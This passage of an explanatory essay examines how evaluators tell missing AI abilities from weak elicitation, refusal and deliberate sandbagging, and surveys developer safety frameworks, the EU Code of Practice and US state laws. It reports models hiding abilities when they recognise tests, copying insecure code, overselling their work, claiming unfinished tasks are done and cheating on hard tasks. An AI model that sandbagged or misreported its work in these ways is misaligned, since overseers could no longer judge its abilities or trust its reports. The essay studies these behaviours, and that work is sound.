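| The model lacks the ability | Real attempts that fail | Fine-tuning also fails; the model still fails when given the earlier steps |
| The test didn't draw the ability out | Failed, misdirected or unfinished attempts | A change that gives nothing away about the answer raises the score |
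| The model openly declined | A refusal, or an answer that admits to leaving something out | A version trained not to refuse succeeds |
| The model held back | Weak answers that look like real attempts | The score depends on what a high score would lead to, or is worse than guessing |

A missing ability is the hardest of these to establish, because poor elicitation could also explain any failed attempt. Giving a model part of the solution can narrow the possibilities. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* tested 12 leading models that handle images and video this way. When the models were given correct answers to the earlier steps, 54% of their errors on reasoning tasks disappeared, so earlier mistakes had caused those errors. On tasks about space and time, 72–75% of the errors remained. Errors that remain are better evidence of missing abilities, although a better prompt might still fix some of them.

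The way failures increase with difficulty is also informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a model trained to write programs. The researchers gave it chains of simple operations on text, such as converting it to lower case and then removing every third character. Each extra operation cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three, whereas a programmer who can chain two operations can chain ten. This looks like a real limit, though step-by-step prompting, which became well known only the following year, might have helped.

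The best evidence of under-elicitation is a simple change that improves the score without telling the model anything about the task. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models reason more briefly and check their work less often when their prompts contain extra material. The researchers took the reasoning that two models had produced with such prompts on difficult mathematics problems, and added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." Both models recovered part of the accuracy they had lost. The sentence helped more when the researchers also removed the extra material, so the long prompt was still reducing the models' accuracy.

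Refusals are usually obvious from transcripts. Partial refusals are harder to spot, because a model may answer the harmless half of a question and leave out the rest. The evaluator can record a refusal if the model discloses the omission, but otherwise the answer looks like the best the model can do.

A score below chance is one of the few signs of holding back that a single test can provide. A model that knows nothing about 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right by guessing, and it has less than one chance in a thousand of getting 10 or fewer. A score of 25 doesn't rule out holding back, but a score of 10 suggests that the model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them. Before drawing that conclusion, the evaluator has to check for other causes, such as a faulty answer key or questions that exploit a common misconception.

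### The Codex definition of misalignment

The Codex paper also proposed a way to distinguish a model that can't do what the user wants from one that can but doesn't. On its definition, a model is misaligned if it gives output B where the user would prefer output A, and two further conditions hold:

1. The model is capable of giving A.
2. The model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

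A model that can't produce A is merely incompetent. The researchers offered these conditions as sufficient for misalignment and conceded in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties".

The definition doesn't require deciding whether a model has intentions. OpenAI had trained Codex to predict the next token in existing code, so the researchers thought it was better described as "trying" to continue a prompt in the usual way than as trying to help. If that description is right, Codex should follow buggy code with more buggy code, even when it could write something better.

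To test this, the researchers took 30 problems from HumanEval and wrote a subtly wrong solution to each, with mistakes such as a loop that runs once too often. They then tested Codex on 158 problems, placing three solved examples before each one. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger versions of the model. An instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones.

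The researchers concluded that Codex was misaligned. Its results after good examples are fair evidence for the first condition. They assumed the second, reasoning that someone could easily fine-tune Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code. They also considered whether the buggy examples had confused Codex because they were unlike anything in its training, but thought this was unlikely to matter much, since public code is full of such mistakes.

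### What later models do with flawed examples

The Codex paper predicted that this kind of misalignment would probably persist, and might get worse, as models grew. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an early follow-up, found the same weakness. A single potential bug in an unfinished program cut one small model's pass rate by more than half.

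In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to complete lines of code that programmers had once got wrong. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of these correctly, compared with 29.85% of ordinary lines. On average, 44.44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to the original programmer's. This is weaker evidence about the effect of a flawed prompt, because the models saw only the code before the faulty line. They may have memorised the old mistakes, or the lines may just have been harder.

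Strong reasoning models cope much better, at least in mathematics. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models one or two incorrect draft solutions and told them to check each draft before writing their own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ten fairly hard AIME problems from 2024, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
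|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |

Telling the models that a draft was wrong generally didn't prevent the drop. GPT-OSS-20B therefore seems to meet the Codex definition, since it could solve about half of the problems and had every indication that the user wanted a correct answer. But it would be strange to say that it wasn't trying. When Cheng and colleagues examined answers to an arithmetic puzzle, they found that the models' new solutions were similar in structure to the wrong drafts. This looks more like distraction than reluctance, and the Codex definition doesn't distinguish between the two.

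Reasoning may explain some of the difference between models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models which answer without reasoning first make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Larger models were more affected, as OpenAI had predicted. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. But the Qwen3 models in *Contextual Drag* lost accuracy even though they were reasoning. This may be because a wrong argument about a hard problem is more misleading than a list of past mistakes on easy steps.

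#### Coding agents in insecure projects

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran the closest modern counterpart to the Codex experiment. They removed code from real software projects at places where programmers had once left a memory-safety flaw, and asked agents to write the missing part. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure.

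All five agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote less secure code in the insecure projects. The share of attempts that compiled and withstood a known attack fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, with an average of 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. A warning not to copy bugs and a general reminder about security each reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

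The researchers then asked the agents to review their flawed code, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead to explain their choices, the agents attributed the flawed part to following similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases.

These results fit the Codex definition better than the original experiment did. The agents could usually write the secure version, and often recognised the flaw during a review. But that doesn't show that they noticed it while writing. The default prompt also didn't mention security, and programmers usually want new code to match the old. The runs with an explicit security reminder are stronger evidence, because the agents had been told what the user wanted.

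A second experiment suggests that the effect depends on how much the agent has to read to do the task. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues had three agents write web applications in a folder that already contained unrelated applications. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new ones that were correct and secure by only 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure existing applications raised it by 4.4.

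### How "capable" became testable

Both conditions in the Codex definition depend on the word "capable". Beth Barnes, who helped write the definition, described two ways to test whether a model is capable of a task in a 2021 call for research on evaluating alignment. The direct way is to get the model to do the task by changing the prompt, fine-tuning it on far less data than its original training used, or altering its internal workings. The indirect way is to show that the model can do a second task that requires the first. For example, a model that can add three-digit numbers is presumably capable of adding single digits, even if it gets single-digit sums wrong when asked for them.

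Barnes also listed signs of "obvious" misalignment. One is that the model gives a wrong answer even though its output in another context shows it could give the right one. Another is that its answers improve with a prompt that wouldn't help a person, such as one that presents a question as a text to complete. She also listed what the largest models of 2021 probably could do, such as spell English almost perfectly, and what they probably couldn't, such as mental arithmetic with more than a few digits. Someone grading outputs could therefore treat a misspelling as misalignment and an arithmetic error with large numbers as incompetence. Such lists go out of date with each new generation of models.

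She also suggested using a model's probabilities to test whether it "knows" that a line contains a bug. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues tried something similar on small open models in *Model See, Model Do* (2026), using pairs of buggy and corrected lines. When the models wrote code, they reproduced the buggy lines far more often than the corrected ones. But they favoured the corrected lines when the researchers compared the lowest or highest token probability in each line. On a different measure, they favoured the buggy line if only that line had appeared in training. Whether a model seems to know that a line is buggy can therefore depend on the measure the researcher chooses.

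Readers of Barnes's post objected that users want code to be short and clear as well as correct, so a bug doesn't prove misalignment unless the model could have done better on everything the user cares about. This matters for the coding agents, whose users may also value consistency.

The other objection was that nobody can be sure that one task requires another without looking inside the model, which may have found a different route. One reply was that the indirect test does need some assumptions about what happens inside, and that a model might use knowledge in its plans without being able to state it, as people sometimes do. An evaluator could then fail to elicit knowledge that the model was using elsewhere.

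### A model that succeeds only after fine-tuning

Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of tasks that involve finding security flaws, and 60% after fine-tuning on 200 worked examples. By the Codex definition, it was already capable before the fine-tuning, because 200 examples are tiny compared with its original training data. If it could also tell that the user wanted it to find the flaws, it was misaligned.

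That verdict covers several very different cases, all with the same scores of 10% and 60%. The examples may have shown the model which kind of answer to give, in which case the evaluator could probably have done the same with a better prompt. They may have taught it a trick that works only on these tasks, as in the noughts and crosses example. Or the model may have been holding back until the training overrode this.

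The data limit is also very generous, since even 100,000 expert solutions would be well within it for a modern model. Codex itself had too much additional training to count as elicitation. According to the Codex paper, turning a version of GPT-3 into Codex took about as much computing power as training that version originally, so Codex's programming skill is no evidence that GPT-3 already had it.

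One participant in the discussion of Barnes's post suggested counting only "minimal" fine-tuning, which reveals what the model already knew without adding knowledge, but admitted that there was no precise criterion for this. Later work measures how much a model absorbs from its training examples but doesn't set a cut-off. If the fine-tuning is very light, the Codex definition works reasonably well as a test for hidden ability. It doesn't test effort, because it doesn't show why the ability stayed hidden.

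### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. To support a claim of sandbagging, an evaluator needs evidence that the model's low score serves some purpose, such as avoiding restrictions that a high score would bring. As with the conditional analysis of ability, the evaluator is looking for the best explanation of the output.

An evaluator can check whether a model is failing to try by changing only the apparent purpose of the test. Suppose a model solves 70% of 200 tasks when the instructions mention no consequences, but 50% of another 200 equally hard tasks when the instructions say that a high score will lead to restrictions. The standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a 20-point gap. The extra sentence might have distracted the model, so the evaluator should also try an irrelevant sentence of the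 same length.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. It differs from sandbagging because a model may recognise a test and still do its best. But it makes test results harder to apply to ordinary use, since a model that recognises a test could hide a dangerous ability or behave more carefully than it normally would. It also weakens the comparison above, because a model that recognises both versions as tests may underperform equally in both.

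Experiments with password-locked models can't show how often ordinary models sandbag. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a more everyday problem: current models oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. They do this mostly on large or difficult tasks and on work that software can't easily check. On very difficult, long-running tasks, they quite often cheat without saying so, which is consistent with METR's finding about GPT-5.6 Sol.

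These are one researcher's impressions. The behaviour also differs from sandbagging, which makes a model appear less able than it is, whereas a model that wrongly claims to have finished appears more able. The two can still produce the same low score if the grader notices the missing work. OpenAI's 2021 Codex paper warned of something similar, that a capable model trained on users' approval might write code that looks good but does something the user doesn't want.

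### A published rule on effort

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons. If it helps, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It must not give a deliberately weaker answer while implying that this is the best it can do. The constitution also treats secretly withholding effort on assigned work as a safety matter, because people can't oversee a model whose abilities they misjudge.

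OpenAI's 2021 Codex paper gives a simpler description of an ideal coding model, which would "always write the best code it was capable of" and follow the user's instructions. This leaves little room for refusal, which is understandable for a code-completion tool but wouldn't suit a model that people might ask to build a weapon. Anthropic's rule allows refusal as long as it is visible.

If a model reliably followed the rule, evaluators could count its refusals and know that any remaining failures came from missing ability or poor elicitation. But the constitution describes what Anthropic wants, so evaluators still have to test whether a given model complies. The rule also can't help with shortfalls that the model doesn't notice. For example, an agent can't disclose that it copied an insecure pattern if it didn't recognise the pattern as insecure.

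### Whose failure it is

If a model covertly holds back, its training has failed, since the developer wanted a model that either does its best or openly refuses. If a poor prompt or a small budget caused the low score, the tester's method failed. An open refusal may not be a failure if the developer intended it, but the tester is wrong to record it as inability. If the model lacks the ability, the low score is accurate, though training may have fallen short of a performance target.

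In cases like the coding agents', the poor result comes partly from how the models were trained and partly from how they are tested. Training produced models that copy insecure code even though they can often recognise it as insecure. A tester who used only insecure projects would also underestimate how securely the agents can write code.

A single score usually combines failures with several of these causes, so evaluators have to sort the failures one by one. In the earlier invented example, the model solved 55 of 100 security tasks at first and 70 with ten times the tokens, so 15 of the original failures were due to the testing method. Suppose the model openly refuses six of the other 30, and a version trained not to refuse solves four of them. After light fine-tuning, the model solves five more. The tester may have failed to elicit an ability the model already had, the model may have learned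 to do those five tasks from the fine-tuning examples, or it may have held back earlier. Further tests would be needed to distinguish these explanations. The model probably can't do the remaining 21 tasks.

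## What do safety frameworks and laws require of a developer's elicitation?

The developer in the invented example reported 55 solved tasks for a model that could solve at least 70. Whether it broke a rule depends largely on what it had promised. Most detailed rules on elicitation come from developers' own safety frameworks. The European Union has a rule on elicitation in a code that developers can choose to sign. California and New York mainly require developers to publish a framework and follow it.

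### What the companies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers and identifies commitments on elicitation in seven of them. Microsoft promises to scale its elicitation effort to the resources of attackers in its threat models. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages. xAI, which is not among the seven, includes among its conditions for release that a system answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This limits the system's propensity to answer, so a very capable model can pass by refusing.

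The table compares Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It includes an older Anthropic policy because the newer one dropped most of its wording on elicitation.

| Framework | Effort promised | Attacker assumed | Allowance for later improvements | When the company tests again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (replaced) | Tests without safety training, and at least basic fine-tuning | A realistic attacker, who might bypass the safeguards or steal the weights | Informal forecasts up to the next round of tests | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of better elicitation |
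| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Significant effort" to investigate risks | Described in the thresholds, with no matching rule for tests | Plans for monitoring risk over time | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Highest settings, almost no refusals, best available scaffolds | The attacker in each threat model | Treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound | For each new frontier model, and after major changes such as allowing fine-tuning |
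| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" | None named in the passage on elicitation | Tries to cover systems that people will probably build with the model | At first release, then for versions with meaningful new abilities |

OpenAI has made the most specific of the current promises. Under its April 2025 framework, which it began revising in August 2026, tests should approximate everything the attacker in the threat model could extract from the model OpenAI plans to release. A tester who followed this couldn't count refusals as inability, or use a poor scaffold when a better one was available. But the passage on elicitation sets no token budget, although larger budgets greatly improved results in AISI's security tests. A developer could therefore use a small budget and still argue that it had chosen the highest settings and the best scaffold.

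OpenAI also makes fine-tuning depend on the access it expects attackers to have, such as when it releases a model's weights. Anthropic's older policy assumed that someone might steal the weights. This difference matters because Che and colleagues found that changes to a model can recover abilities that prompts don't reveal. A developer that tests only with prompts and scaffolds may therefore learn little about what someone could do with stolen weights.

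Anthropic's May 2025 policy required it to demonstrate that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. It had to test versions without the safety training that might hide an ability, and consider what scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts would add. It also had to check that low scores weren't caused by a badly designed test. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, commits Anthropic only to putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and into sharing what it finds. Anthropic may still test just as thoroughly, and its Risk Reports must describe the evaluations and their results. But the policy no longer contains a specific requirement that a weak test would violate.

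Google DeepMind's wording is softer than OpenAI's. In the September 2025 version of its framework, quoted by METR, the company "seeks" to give the model suitable scaffolds, to make it "more likely" that the tests also cover systems people will build later. This aim usefully extends beyond the model's abilities at release, but it would be hard to show that the company had not sought to meet it. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which supplement the company's critical levels in certain areas.

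### Who checks the companies

The companies mostly judge their own compliance. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

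Anthropic provides for more outside scrutiny, though much of it is optional or narrow. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures. That reviewer could notice a late Risk Report but wouldn't assess the quality of the tests behind it. A separate external review of a Risk Report covers the quality of the analysis, and Anthropic must choose reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead. This review is required in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and also leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, asks for a review.

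### The numbers Anthropic abandoned

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set the effort for elicitation at 1% of compute, which would be $5 million for a model that took $500 million worth of computing power to train. It also called for a sixfold buffer between the point at which test results would trigger an alarm and the point of danger.

The buffer had to cover both the growth of models between tests and anything the tests missed. Let $B$ be the buffer, $r$ the growth in effective compute between two rounds of tests, and $g$ the compute-equivalent gain from techniques the testers overlooked. If the two effects multiply, a model stays below the threshold until the next test only if

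$$rg \le B$$

Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase, so with $B = 6$ and $r = 4$, $g$ could be at most 1.5. The research that AISI cites found gains of five- to twentyfold, so one important missed technique could have used up the whole buffer.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both rules with more general requirements to match the effort expected of attackers and to estimate informally how later progress would affect the results. It argued that specific methods go out of date, and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be. The second argument is fair, because by the calculation above, six was probably too small. But it is harder to notice that a margin has shrunk when there is no number to compare it with.

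In a review of its first year under the original policy, Anthropic disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation, and in one area it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low, but step-by-step reasoning was well known by then, so an evaluation without it would have failed METR's stopping rule.

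The company also extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval encouraged rushed work. Less frequent testing can therefore improve elicitation, but a newly discovered technique may go untested for longer.

The February 2026 rewrite changed what Anthropic must do after a doubtful result. Until then, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, and if it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Under version 3.4, it commits to delay mainly if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, or that every competitor that will soon match them has strong safety measures.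 Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

Without the old rule, an inconclusive test does not automatically trigger safeguards. It becomes one piece of evidence in a risk assessment that Anthropic's chief executive and another senior official approve. For weapons that a novice might make with a model's help, the company plans to maintain or strengthen its existing protections, so a test that misses this ability matters less.

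### Safety margins

A developer that doubts its own tests can add safeguards before the measured score reaches the threshold. Suppose it treats a model as below a threshold $T$ only if

$$s + G + 1.645 \times \text{SE} < T$$

where $s$ is the measured score, $G$ is an allowance for the elicitation gap, and SE is the standard error. The factor 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% allowance for sampling error. In the invented example, $T$ is 65 tasks out of 100. If larger budgets have typically added 15 tasks to earlier models' scores, a model that solves 45 gets an adjusted score of about 68, and the developer treats it as above the threshold. A model that solves 40 gets about 63 and stays below.

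Choosing $G$ is the difficult part. The developer can estimate it from earlier models, but a new model may benefit more from extra effort, as newer models did in AISI's tests. A margin large enough to cover every possibility would put almost every model above the threshold, so nobody could use the threshold to identify which models need safeguards.

Google DeepMind (2025) takes a less formal approach, applying some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Magic, a smaller developer, promised to halt development if its models passed certain benchmark scores before its evaluations for dangerous capabilities were ready.

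### Precautionary classification

A developer can also apply a threshold's safeguards to a model because tests can't show that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic's older policy required this, and Anthropic anticipated in a footnote that it might be in this position for a long time with models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold. In May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on this basis.

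In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, which was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. But it acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised with the previous model. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar argument, so the exact classification mattered less.

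#### OpenAI from ChatGPT agent to Astra

OpenAI has repeatedly used precautionary classification. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it met the threshold of meaningfully helping a novice cause severe biological harm. The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran that summer didn't settle the question either.

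In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. It was the first model the company launched at that level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI faced the same uncertainty about whether Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, describes evaluations from the previous few days that indicated significant advances in coding and security. From these and expert assessments, the company had concluded the night before publication that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred on 18 August to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. The company named Astra as Critical on 1 September.

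The August announcement disrupted OpenAI's research because the company's framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as at release. But if OpenAI had waited for certainty, its researchers might have spent those weeks running a model with Critical abilities under weaker controls.

Precautionary classification reduces the damage from under-elicitation. Once OpenAI had applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, it mattered much less whether the tests had missed some knowledge of known biological threats. However, the developer still has to decide whether the model has reached the next threshold. Anthropic's older policy therefore required a second assessment whenever the company moved a model up a level. OpenAI's first Critical classification in cybersecurity came only seven months after its first High one, so developers may not have much time for the harder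 test.

A precautionary label is also less informative to outsiders. "High" may mean that a model has the ability or that the company couldn't rule it out, and a government deciding how urgently to protect its networks, for example, would need to respond differently to each. OpenAI made the difference clear in these cases, but a company that didn't explain the label could use it to hide how little testing it had done.

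### The European rule

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations has systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, though the article doesn't mention elicitation. They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Their other duties are to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

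Appendix 3.2 of the Code of Practice's safety chapter, which METR reproduces, requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The techniques must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The appendix suggests adjusting the computing power used during the test, rate limits, scaffolds and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The elicitation must also match likely misusers' abilities and the model's expected use.

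The Code's standard is more demanding than any of the current company promises above. OpenAI's framework calls for the best available scaffolds, but the Code applies the state of the art to elicitation as a whole. That standard rises over time. A security test with a budget of a few million tokens might have been acceptable in 2025, but is much harder to defend now that AISI has published evidence that larger budgets reveal more capability.

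The Code doesn't require developers to find every ability. A developer can minimise a risk without eliminating it, and can't use a technique that doesn't exist yet. For example, the original testers of GPT-4 Turbo would not have breached such a rule by failing to anticipate Naptime, but they might have breached it by allowing the model too few attempts.

The wording leaves room for dispute about what counts as state of the art. If it means what leading developers usually do, they could lower the standard by all testing less. If it means the best published technique, a small company may have to match the work of AISI or METR. The listed techniques are examples, so a developer could defend leaving out fine-tuning with good evidence that it would add nothing.

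Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for uncertainty, and the Code gives under-elicitation as an example. Under Measure 4.2, they may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. A developer that knows its tests were weak can therefore partly compensate with a wider margin, but it must still meet the separate standard for elicitation.

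Signatories must usually also bring in qualified independent evaluators. Exceptions apply, for example, if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable.

#### What following the Code proves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 applies to developers whether or not they sign. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard with special legal status. A developer that doesn't follow the Code must show the European Commission that it has another adequate means of complying.

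Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance. The Act gives developers a formal presumption of conformity for meeting a harmonised standard, but not for following the Code. The Commission could therefore still find that a company that signed the Code fell short on elicitation. A company that ignored the Code could also comply with Article 55 by testing just as well in a different way.

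#### The Commission's powers

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers whose models were already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can also ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

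The Commission's power to evaluate models is particularly relevant to elicitation, because from documents alone it could check whether a developer had fine-tuned its model but would struggle to tell how well. With access to the model, its experts could play the role of METR's second team and see whether known methods quickly raised the score. If they did, the developer would need to explain why its own score was lower.

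The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a company that refuses to provide access or supplies misleading information. How strictly the Commission will interpret "state-of-the-art" elicitation will become clear only from its decisions. Deciding whether a developer was negligent also raises the question of what a careful developer would have done.

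### California and New York

GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Their influence is clearest in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its most advanced models. The framework must describe how the company defines its thresholds and assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't specify how hard the company must try to elicit those capabilities.

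SB 53 therefore mostly requires developers to keep their own commitments. A developer that commits in its published framework to testing with the best available scaffolds, and then uses a basic one, fails to comply with that framework. The same test might be lawful if the framework promised only "appropriate" evaluations. A framework that did not describe how the company assesses capabilities would breach the duty to publish.

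Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far third parties were involved. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about its compliance with the framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. So a developer that honestly reported 55 solved tasks after careful tests probably wouldn't break this rule if someone else later reached 70. A developer that published only the 55 when it knew an internal run had reached 70 might well break it.

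The state doesn't rerun a developer's tests. Its emergency services office receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also protects employees who report certain dangers, which matters for elicitation because the staff who ran the tests may be the only people who know that a promised step didn't happen.

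Companies can keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. It did so in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. Removing the elicitation standard from the policy in 2026 therefore did not in itself breach SB 53. Whether it was a breach depends on what Anthropic committed to in the compliance document.

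New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks, but the law sets no minimum standard for elicitation. Developers must generally report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. This office might notice poor testing sooner than a prosecutor who waits for complaints, but how much it finds will depend on its staff and on what companies must disclose.

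### The same tests under different rules

The table applies the rules to invented cases. The answers are only probable, because they depend on the exact promise and how regulators interpret it.

| Rule | Probably a breach | Probably not a breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Testing for cyberattacks only with a version that refuses a third of the tasks | Missing an ability that a scaffold invented after release brings out |
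| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Publishing no Risk Report for nine months | Leaving out fine-tuning after a serious investigation, and reporting this openly |
| EU Code | Stopping at a small budget while scores are still rising steeply, although attackers could afford more | Missing an ability after a careful search with the best known methods |
| California's SB 53 | Skipping a test that the published framework promises | Weak elicitation that meets a vague published promise |
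| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Falsely claiming that fine-tuning took place | Weak elicitation that the developer describes accurately |

Breaking a purely voluntary promise may damage a company's reputation without leading to a fine. The same conduct can breach one rule and satisfy another. If the developer in the example had promised only "appropriate" tests and stopped at 55 tasks to save a few thousand dollars, it might comply with SB 53 but breach Article 55.

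The state laws also give cautious lawyers a reason to keep published promises vague. A company that specifies a budget, a scaffold and a fine-tuning method can break the law by departing from any of them, while a promise of "appropriate" tests is much harder to break. A fixed legal standard would remove the advantage of being vague, but it could soon be out of date. A law written in 2023 might have required step-by-step prompting and overlooked large token budgets. For this reason, when Anthropic proposed a federal law, it favoured public disclosure over specific technical requirements. The EU's approach avoids fixing a method in law, but somebody then has to decide what the state of the art was at the time of the test.

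## When can a developer be faulted for under-eliciting?

A court or regulator that learns a developer's tests missed an ability still has to decide whether the developer did anything wrong. It could fault the developer for any missed ability, only for making less than a reasonable effort to find it, or only for claiming more than the tests showed.

The same conduct can be a fault under one of these standards but not another. A developer that searches carefully, misses an ability and describes its results modestly is at fault only under the first. One that barely tests its model and admits this has made no false claim, but it hasn't made a reasonable effort. One that tests carefully and then says its model "cannot" help attackers has claimed too much, even if nobody ever finds that it can.

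### Fault for every missed ability

The first standard is the easiest to apply, because nobody has to investigate how well the developer tested. But elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so even an excellent evaluator will sometimes miss a capability. It would be unfair to blame that evaluator as if it had been careless.

The standard is easier to defend as a rule about who pays. Under strict liability, a company must pay for losses even if it was not at fault, so having to pay implies no criticism of the company. The company profits from the model, so it arguably should also bear the losses.

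However, strict liability gives weak incentives when a harm is large enough to bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion and a model with a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. The first three columns below give his figures, and the others follow from them.

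| Regime | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost | Expected harm prevented by the extra spending | Developer's own expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million | $20 million |

The developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so under strict liability it would save money by stopping at the basic regime, even though the comprehensive one would be better for society. If the developer could escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care, it would have a reason to spend more. How strong that reason is depends on whether courts reward the extra care.

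### Negligence and the duty to test

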